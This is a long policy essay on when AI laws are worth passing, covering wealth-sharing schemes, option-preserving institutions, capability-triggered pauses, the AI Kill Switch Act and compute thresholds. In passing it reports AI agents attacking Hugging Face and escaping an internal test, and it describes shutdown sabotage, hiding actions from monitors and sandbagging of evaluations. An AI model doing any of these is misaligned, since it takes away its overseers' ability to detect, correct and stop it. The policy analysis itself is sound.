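The EU's postponement took effect six days before the duties for sensitive uses of AI were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on schedule had already spent the money by then, and the delay gave more time to those that had done nothing.

Suppose waiting to comply saves a company €2 million if legislators postpone a deadline, because it can spend the money later and the technical standards will be clearer by then. If they keep the deadline, waiting costs the company €3 million in rushed work and lost sales. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 60%. A company that put that chance at 30% in 2025 may well put it higher now. Early compliance would disappear if companies started work later, even if none of them broke the law.

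Postponement doesn't remove every reason to prepare. A hospital can still demand documentation in a contract, and an applicant can still sue an employer for discrimination. The EU also kept the start date for general-purpose models, so the developers that signed its code face the same deadline as before. Postponement is likely to do the most damage to the high-risk duties. Under the fastest forecasts, transformative AI arrives before those duties begin, so they depend more than the other rules on companies acting early. The postponement has given those companies a reason to wait.

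## The case that wealth-sharing laws gain value after transformative AI

A safety rule that starts after transformative AI arrives can do little about its arrival unless companies prepare early. A law that shares out AI profits depends much less on early preparation, because most of those profits would not exist before transformative AI arrives. If the law took effect a year late, the public would lose a year of payments but could still collect the rest. Such laws count against the sceptic's premise that no law is worth more after arrival than before.

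Alaska did something similar with oil. The state raised $900 million by selling drilling leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976, a year before the pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund had little to invest at first, but it has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. Senator Bernie Sanders cites it as a precedent for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

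### The Windfall Clause

The best-known early proposal for sharing wealth from AI, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested that AI companies voluntarily promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. They would make the promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. It would be legally binding, and the amount would depend on a company's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

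The clause works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

- On the first $268 billion, it owes nothing.
- On the next $2.412 trillion, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion.
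- On the remaining $2.32 trillion, it owes 20%, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the company's profit. The table applies the same brackets to other profits, with world output unchanged.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.07% | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $7.3 billion | 0.7% |
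| $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488 billion | 9.8% |
| $30 trillion | 11% | $6.4 trillion | 21% |

When profit rises from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, the payment rises 67-fold. Such a clause is worth almost nothing in an ordinary economy but a great deal if a few AI companies earn a noticeable share of the world's income.

It was also cheap to sign in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, though a rate of exactly 10% gives about $1 billion. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in cash.

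The low expected cost is also why they think American law would allow the promise. Courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could know when they made it. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, although the company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. The options were reasonable pay in 2005 because nobody could count on such a gain.

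Both arguments are weaker now. A leading AI company could hardly estimate its chance of enormous profits at only 1% today. At 20%, O'Keefe and colleagues' figures would give an expected cost of about $13 billion, and more if the profits came before 2060. Shareholders would also have better grounds to object.

### Which taxes would work, and when

A tax also applies to companies that would never sign a voluntary clause. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how tax systems would have to change if machines could do nearly all economically valuable work. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.

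Modern governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of economic output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, roughly as it does today, labour taxes can raise at most half of output. If capital received 90%, they could raise less than 10%. American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP in total, and labour taxes alone could not raise that much once capital's share passed about 71%. If the economy grew fast enough, labour taxes might still bring in more dollars than before, but workers would receive a much smaller share of output.

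Korinek and Lockwood would first shift the tax burden to consumption, because people still buy things when few of them earn wages. A government could tax AI services sold to consumers through its existing value-added tax. Taxes on computing hardware or robots would mostly do harm at this stage, because they would discourage firms from investing in equipment that makes the economy richer.

Those taxes become more useful in a second, much more speculative stage, when AI systems own most capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would not reach the output they used. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing their capital to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking less now leaves more to take later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%.

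Other economists see a reason to tax AI sooner. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon. The right date depends on the economic model, and a tax that starts too early may slow the growth whose gains it is meant to share.

A legislature can deal with this by passing the tax early and setting a high threshold. The Windfall Clause, for example, takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output. Such a tax may have no effect for years, which would be a weakness in a safety rule but can be intentional in a profits tax.

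The threshold also helps separate ordinary profits from economic rents, which are returns beyond what investors needed to justify investing. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing rents heavily, because companies would have invested anyway, and rents could be very large if a few companies dominate AI. They also warn that a high profit may simply be the reward for a risky bet that succeeded. Taxing away most of every such profit would discourage further risky investment.

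### Public shares and dividends

Korinek and Lockwood list public funds that own AI shares among the measures to take before labour loses its importance. They regard the shares as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, the shares should rise in value as wage tax revenue falls. If AI stalls, the returns will be modest, but the government can still tax wages.

A government can buy the shares or take them. If it buys them at the market price, it pays for the growth that investors already expect, so it makes an unusual gain only if AI does better than they expect. The price would rise as transformative AI came to look more likely, so waiting to buy would cost more. A compulsory transfer gives the public the full value of the shares at once, but investors may fear that the government will do it again. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood consider a one-off tax on existing capital impractical,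 though efficient in theory.

A dividend can pay out money raised by any of these methods. Alaska, for example, combines one with a fund. Money from the Windfall Clause would go to organisations that served the common good, perhaps by retraining workers or paying for community service. Another option is universal basic capital, in which each citizen personally owns AI shares. A future government would find these shares harder to take back than a promised dividend, though people short of money might sell them before most of the rise in their value.

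An annual dividend can also conflict with the purpose of holding the shares. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so a fund that promised to pay out 5% of its value each year would have to sell shares to do it. After ten years it would have about 60% of the shares it started with. If transformative AI arrived then, the public would have given up much of the gain in exchange for smaller, earlier payments.

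### How far the proposals have got

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to the fund, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and could use its votes to block company decisions it judged harmful.

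Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a much smaller transfer, in which the leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to an American public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). If his plan covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the fund would start with about $700 billion and could pay each American roughly $100 a year. The companies would have to become ten times as valuable for that payment to match Sanders's dividend.

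The table shows how far the main American plans have got.

| Plan | What the government would get | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion | Agreed in 2025 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies, without payment | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Altman's proposal | 5% of leading AI companies, as a gift | Reported in July 2026, no deal announced |
| Trump's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Not specified | "I might," he told TIME in October 2026 |

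Sanders's bill will be hard to pass, according to The New Republic. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so he would have to introduce it again. Even if the incoming Democratic majorities supported it, President Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service has also warned that the companies or their shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

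The Trump administration now owns stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. But Trump said in November that legal worries, including possible charges of insider trading, had put him off taking a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI has discussed a public stake, but Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

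Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be interested in public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a reason to protect it, so a small gift of shares is weak evidence that a company would accept a large tax later.

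### What cannot be left until later

A sceptic might agree that the profits will need sharing but see no reason to legislate now, because an AI far more capable than people could presumably design a better tax than any committee could today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this reasoning for some problems. For instance, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, spending more on searching for drugs by hand today has limited benefit.

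They think waiting for AI to solve a problem fails when the problem arrives before AI can help, or when the chance to solve it disappears first. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. People who seize power with moderately capable AI would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

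For wealth-sharing, this suggests that legislators need to decide early whether the public has any claim on AI profits. They could leave tax rates or the size of a dividend until they know how large the profits are. But if they also leave the public's claim undecided, the people who control the most capable AI may have the greatest influence over the decision.

Agreement should also be easier before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each choosing between a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence and a 20% chance of controlling everything. They expect both countries to prefer the guarantee. Suppose a country values wealth by its square root, so four times the wealth is only twice as good. If controlling everything is worth 1, the guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. Once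 a country has won, though, it can only lose by sharing, so it no longer has this reason to agree.

That bargain is possible only while the rivals are unsure of winning. Under the same square-root rule, a country that puts its chance of winning at *p* will accept a guaranteed share only if it is larger than *p*². Two rivals who each expect to win half the time would need just over 25% each, so many splits would satisfy both. If both were 90% sure of winning, each would demand more than 81%, and no split could satisfy both. Governments and company leaders who are confident of winning may therefore refuse a deal long before the race is over.

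A promise to share also has to be credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is very difficult to arrange, although they think AI itself might help. Domestic laws have an advantage over agreements between rival superpowers, which have no court above them, because courts can already order a company to pay a tax it has promised to pay.

### Bargaining power before arrival

Until transformative AI arrives, AI companies need people who could refuse to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine learning researchers influence the industry by choosing where to work. They suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Most of this influence would disappear once AI could do the research. A union could also demand that a company sign a windfall clause, but only while losing its members would slow the company down.

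The same reasoning applies to other workers. Strikes give them leverage because employers lose output, and they have less leverage if machines can do the work. Governments also have leverage now because companies need permission to build data centres and connect them to the power grid. Once most of the data centres are running, a government could still threaten to close them, but closing them would mean giving up tax revenue and services its citizens might depend on.

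However, people who lose their jobs can still vote, and they may want redistribution much more than they did before. History gives some support to Leicht's view that disruption makes drastic measures easier to pass. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the modern income tax and VAT among tax innovations that governments adopted, sometimes belatedly, in response to major economic shifts. They still became central to public finance.

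Demand for redistribution may therefore rise while workers' power to insist on it falls. Which matters more depends on the order of events. If many people lose their jobs while companies still depend on human researchers and official permission, voters could win generous terms even without an early law. If a company automates its research first and most other workers notice little until much later, those workers may lose their leverage before they have a reason to use it. The speed-up at Anthropic came before most American firms had adopted AI, which makes the second order plausible.

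### Keeping the profits within reach

Even a well-timed tax will raise little if companies can move their profits abroad. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that companies already avoid corporate income tax by shifting profits and transferring intellectual property between countries. AI could make this worse, because companies can move a model's weights to another country, whereas the oil companies that Alaska taxed could not move the oil fields. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that taxes on capital will become more important than taxes on labour as AI raises the income from capital, but says that they would often require international cooperation.

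A consumption tax avoids much of the problem because customers are harder to move than profits. A public shareholding does too, if the government holds the same kind of shares as private investors. The company could then hide profits from the government only by hiding them from its other owners. Neither method protects the public completely, since a company might create a separate business for its next model and leave the public with shares in the old one.

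A company could also avoid most of what it owes under the Windfall Clause by splitting up. If the company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example became two companies, each earning $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. To prevent this, the clause would have to count related companies as one, and its drafters would need to anticipate more complicated arrangements. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that careful drafting can reduce such evasion, but that the clause probably cannot stop a company determined to break its promise.

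### Keeping the law in place

A legislature can also repeal a wealth-sharing law just when it starts to raise serious money. Alaska's constitution prevents legislators from spending the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but it does not guarantee the annual dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Both the fund and the dividend survived, and any politician who tried to abolish the dividend would have to take it from every voter.

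An AI fund created by an ordinary act of Congress would have less protection than Alaska's. Its early dividends might create the same kind of support, which is one argument for paying something before transformative AI arrives, even though that means selling shares. A windfall clause written as a contract is outside the legislature's direct control, but enforcing it requires someone with the right and the resources to sue. Anthropic abandoned its voluntary pledge to stop development, which shows that a company can drop an inconvenient promise when no outsider can enforce it.

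Repeal becomes more likely if the richest companies come to dominate the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who stand to gain massive power from AI to fight harder for it as their prospects become clearer, and conclude that the restrictions have to come early. But companies could later use the same influence to repeal an early law, so this argument works only if the law also limits how powerful they become. Voting shares, as in Sanders's bill, might do that, though a 5% gift probably would not. Every version depends on the state still being able to make a powerful company pay.

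Public ownership can also weaken other AI laws. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government that owns shares is like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If a public fund's largest holding were OpenAI, an order to withdraw an unsafe OpenAI model would reduce every citizen's dividend. An independent fund with small stakes in many companies would have a smaller conflict of interest, but also less control over each company.

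### Countries without large AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes could still reach the profits when the technology's owners are abroad. Governments could lose a lot of revenue, because about a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes in tax. If an AI agent does the same job, much of that money may become profit or a capital gain, which governments tax far less, and the profit may belong to a foreign company.

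Such a country could charge VAT on AI services from abroad. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a tax on AI use mostly makes foreign models more attractive, but this should not happen if the same VAT applies to domestic and foreign models. A harder problem is that if people lose their wages and receive nothing in their place, they will buy less, and consumption taxes will raise less just when people need more support.

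A richer country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies while they are still comparatively cheap. Norway's oil fund already invests abroad, so its citizens benefit from companies that Norway cannot tax. Poor countries rarely have the money to do this. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause partly for poor countries, because it could distribute money across borders without governments first having to agree on a tax. Sanders and Altman both propose funds for Americans, who live in the country with the most AI profits to tax.

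## The case for preparing powers and institutions instead of detailed rules

A wealth-sharing law can establish the public's claim now and leave the tax rate until legislators know how large the profits are. Some people would handle most AI law this way. They think the most useful thing a legislature can do today is prepare to act quickly later. They favor option-preserving measures, which are laws and institutions that keep stronger action possible without taking it now. If they are right, a law can be valuable even if it forbids nothing before transformative AI arrives.

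### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock gave this view its fullest statement in their April 2026 essay, *Radical Optionality*. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
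- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with libertarians who would leave AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people burned dirtier fuels instead. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and AI may prove as significant militarily. A government that has to intervene unprepared may act harshly and incompetently, which would harm the industry without protecting anyone.

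Winter and Bullock argue against strict early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading reasoning model. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because it can update a definition much faster than a legislature can.

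The "radical" part is the budget. They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. The table lists their main proposals for the United States.

| Need | Present gap | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The federal government abandoned its planned reporting rule | Confidential reports on safety tests and security, followed by independent audits |
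| Warnings from staff | SB 53 protects only some employees who report catastrophic risks | Federal protection for reporting serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Testing | The government's AI testing centre lacks a mandate in statute | A permanent mandate and more money |
| Security | Federal standards for protecting AI secrets are incomplete | Detailed standards, which federal contractors would have to meet |
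| Staff | Companies pay far more than agencies | Higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve corps of outside experts |

Most of this would place little burden on companies. Under the abandoned reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock also oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them, because Congress passes so few laws that it would struggle to correct a mistake.

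Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued for building institutions first. He reasoned that rules against future dangers impose costs immediately but bring benefits later, and that officials who hear warnings that don't come true may ignore the next warning. Government institutes that test AI had gained expertise while attracting much less opposition. He accepted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, because there might be no warning in time to prepare.

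### What Congress can do under a veto

Brundage's triage argument leads to a shorter list of priorities. He considers the existing state laws too weak, because SB 53 makes a company publish a safety policy but does not require the policy to be good or an outsider to check that the company follows it. He wanted states to build on these laws in 2026 and Congress to agree on a federal compromise before the November elections. Illinois added audits, but Congress passed no compromise, even though there were plenty of federal proposals. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint the day after a White House executive order in June, while Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft bill.

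The elections made legislation more likely. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Overcoming a filibuster normally takes 60 Senate votes, so a bill backed by every Democrat would need only four Republicans.

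The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Some Democrats probably wouldn't, because the party disagrees about licensing, liability and taxation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects measures on children's online safety and chip exports to have the best chance.

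Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks Congress can still make progress in four ways:

- It can pass measures that both parties already support, such as making companies protect model weights from theft.
- It can attach AI provisions to defence and budget bills, which a president finds hard to veto.
- Senators can question and reject nominees for jobs that involve AI.
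- Committees can make company staff answer questions under oath, including about safety results they never published.

The second route could pay for much of what Winter and Bullock want. The testing centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of about $15 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Britain spends about 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Hearings don't need the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though for now this is only a request.

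Wiblin doubts that these measures will be enough. He wants to slow AI development while models are around the human level, and he thinks Congress will vote for this only after another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. In the weeks after such an incident, legislators who know little about AI would be writing rules for an angry public. He therefore wants specialists to draft good bills now, while they have time to think.

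He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan, and one of his proposals is meant to turn it into a rule a regulator could apply. AI companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, and the regulator could raise the minimum to slow research. If a company now uses 40% for customers and the minimum rises to 70%, the share left for everything else falls from 60% to 30%. But a company that then doubled its total computing power would have as much for research as before, so the regulator would have to keep raising the minimum. A regulator could find problems like this more easily by working through the proposal before an emergency than during one.

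Wiblin's plan depends on an incident that frightens legislators but leaves them able to respond. His possible warning shots include a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down. A bill passed after that event might come too late to deal with that AI.

### A duty that starts when AI reaches a measured ability

Legislators could avoid some of the last-minute rush by passing rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. Winter and Bullock suggest these if-then rules to keep the law flexible. For example, Congress could require developers to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, but only if the model can do a certain share of AI research by itself.

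Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, writes Parekh (2026), in *AI*. As a legal duty with a capability trigger, the wait could work like this:

1. Congress names the ability and tells an agency to choose the tests and keep them up to date.
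2. The developer, or an outside evaluator, tests each new model before the company puts it to work.
3. The agency examines the results and decides whether the model has reached the trigger.
4. If it has, the wait begins without a new vote in Congress, and the developer can appeal.

A developer could measure its own model fastest, perhaps within days, but it would have a reason to want a low score. An outside evaluator would be more credible and probably slower. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from the start of its staff's work to publication, nearly as long as the longest wait Amodei suggests. Its result would also have been hard to use as a trigger. If the law had applied once AI progress doubled, Anthropic's lawyers could have used the uncertainty in METR's estimate to dispute whether it had.

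Standard tests would be quicker than an investigation inside the company, but Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that any trigger will be either too vague or too easy to manipulate. Companies cannot know in advance what the law requires if an expert panel decides, while a developer facing a precise test might make its model perform below its real ability, which is known as sandbagging. Leicht thought in 2025 that the available tests were nowhere near good enough to prevent this.

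Congress could partly solve the problem by applying the wait to every large new model until an evaluator showed that it lacked the ability. Developers would then no longer gain from slow testing, because they couldn't use the model in the meantime, but they would still gain from a misleadingly low score. The evaluator would need enough access to detect sandbagging, and the rule would sometimes delay harmless models.

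The United States also lacks an agency ready to run such a system. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a bill from the two senators that would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to disclose information to it before deploying a model. Winter and Bullock support building this kind of capacity, but say politicians have treated the bill as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing.

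Leicht also objects that a law with no initial effect gives its sponsors little to show voters. This is less of a problem if Congress puts the conditional duty in a bill that also has immediate effects, such as new funding or whistleblower protection.

### A standing power to order a shutdown

A standing emergency power leaves more to the judgement of officials than an if-then rule, which covers a danger that legislators have described in advance. The leading American proposal for such a power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse in January.

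The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or stop their models, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct that nobody intended. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

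The order would have to match the danger, so the government might begin by limiting access or computing power. The company would carry out the order on its own servers "as soon as practicable", keep the model's weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could then verify this through audits or inspections.

This procedure starts with an incident rather than a test, so somebody has to notice what the system has done and trace it to a developer. After the attack on Hugging Face, no official could have known which company to issue an order to until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents days later. By contrast, the Commerce Department already knew which models it wanted to restrict when it acted against Anthropic in June. A shutdown power could probably work within days or even hours once the government knows where the dangerous system is running, but it is of little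 use before then.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times what the smallest of them earn from it each day.

The bill's scope is a bigger weakness. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the same figure that Winter and Bullock criticise in SB 1047. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to outside users so, on Anadolu Agency's description, it might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Such a model could still build a successor, or escape from an internal test as OpenAI's agents did.

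Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments can abuse them. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they recognise that a government might need to force a company to change its model in a real emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials are far more likely to misuse a kill switch than to stop an attack with it.

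The Anthropic dispute partly supports that warning, but it is also a reason to write limits into the law. A government that lacks a specific AI power may stretch an old one, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. Wiblin proposes letting companies quickly overturn clearly political decisions in court. If judges reviewed an order after the company had obeyed it, the government could still act fast, and the judges could soon end an abusive order.

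### Whether officials would act in time

A power to act later is worth little unless someone recognises the moment and uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that officials have a 70% chance of noticing a danger in time, a 60% chance of then agreeing to act, and an 80% chance that their order still works. Their overall chance of success is only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. The legal power mainly affects the chance that they agree to act. Reporting duties and whistleblowers make them more likely to notice the danger, and good technical staff help at all three steps. This supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on institutions.

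Winter and Bullock assume that institutions take years to build, which is a problem for their plan if the fast forecasts are right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an agency that receives more money that year may still be hiring. They wrote about a ten-year period, and their plan works best if most of that time remains. Under the shortest timelines, Congress would do better to begin with hearings, reporting duties and a reserve corps, since none of them requires a fully staffed new agency.

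Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation may stop being enough, and they expect substantive regulation to become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and severe dangers are appearing. They wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's findings at Anthropic, and someone who takes both seriously might conclude that such regulation is needed now. Their disagreement with people who want strict rules now is therefore partly about how close the danger is.

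Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's proposals by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that his bill with Senator Sanders would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, and permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A compute trigger has a practical advantage over a capability test because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts. But like any fixed compute threshold, it would gradually become less effective as algorithms improve.

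Advocates of early prohibition argue that a decision to wait may be irreversible, because nobody can reliably take back a dangerous model after its weights have spread, whereas Congress can repeal a pause that proves unnecessary. Winter and Bullock reply that strict regulation is also hard to undo, and that research would continue in authoritarian states, a worry Amodei shares. Strict regulation would still be easier to undo than the spread of a dangerous model, which favours a pause if the danger is close and rivals can be persuaded to join. If the danger is decades away, the benefits lost during a long pause matter much more.

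Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, offers a way to combine the two approaches. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and oversight to stop later if they must. A slowdown would then preserve options by giving agencies time to hire people and test their procedures. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would work similarly, but its length would depend on how quickly the government set up the review process. If Congress never funded that process, the temporary pause would become a permanent ban on all the systems it covered.

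## Whether compute and successor systems can still be controlled

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If Congress passed the bill after a company had finished the first transformative system, the pause could only affect later systems. Sceptics and defenders of late laws disagree first about whether it could affect even those. A successor system is a later model built by an earlier one or with substantial help from it. If laws can still stop or shape successor systems, a safety rule that came too late for the first system has missed only that model, but if they can't, it has probably missed all of them.

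The successors may well matter more than the first system, because the main danger of an AI that automates AI research could lie in what it helps to build. A law can therefore be useful even if it takes effect after the first system arrives. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in autumn 2027, the Illinois audits will start too late for it, but in time for the models it works on in 2028.

Besides software, a developer needs chips, electricity and data centers to build a successor system, and these are hard to hide at the scale of a frontier training run. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, repeats a common argument for regulating compute, which is that officials can detect, count and withhold it, and that very few companies make the chips.

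The first system might also find better algorithms while running on chips the company already has, but the company would have to test them, which takes compute. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, halving a company's R&D compute would slow progress by about 27%, and offsetting that would take about 76% more research labour. A company whose researchers were AI systems might add that labour quickly, although those systems would need chips too.

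### What a compute threshold covers

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and these models carry extra duties. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26. New York counts any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward the total, according to the National Law Review, so a company can't stay below the threshold by counting only the first stage of training.

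Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If this growth continues, the leading companies' biggest models will stay above both thresholds. But better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

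| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After three years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

A sixtyfold yearly gain would be very hard to sustain for three years, so the 4.6 × 10^20 figure is a calculation, not a forecast. But even in the tenfold row, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 level of ability falls to 10^23 operations in three years. The European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, as Gomes notes. To keep that level of ability covered, the EU would have to put nearly every general-purpose model in its systemic-risk category.

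If developers need less compute over time to reach a given ability, the effect on a law with a fixed compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. A reporting law would still cover the largest new models but miss models from smaller companies that had caught up with last year's leaders. A ban meant to keep everyone from developing a dangerous ability would fail as soon as someone could develop it with less compute than the threshold.

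Leading companies don't always train bigger models. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If such a successor took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the state laws would not treat it as a frontier model.

The thresholds also leave out the compute a developer uses to run a finished model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. Many models do better if they work on a problem for longer or try many answers. In the paper's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute on each answer. A company might pay for long answers from a model that was designing its next product. Barnett thinks inspectors may still be able to cope, because dangerous results that took a lot of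 compute to produce might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors would already be watching.

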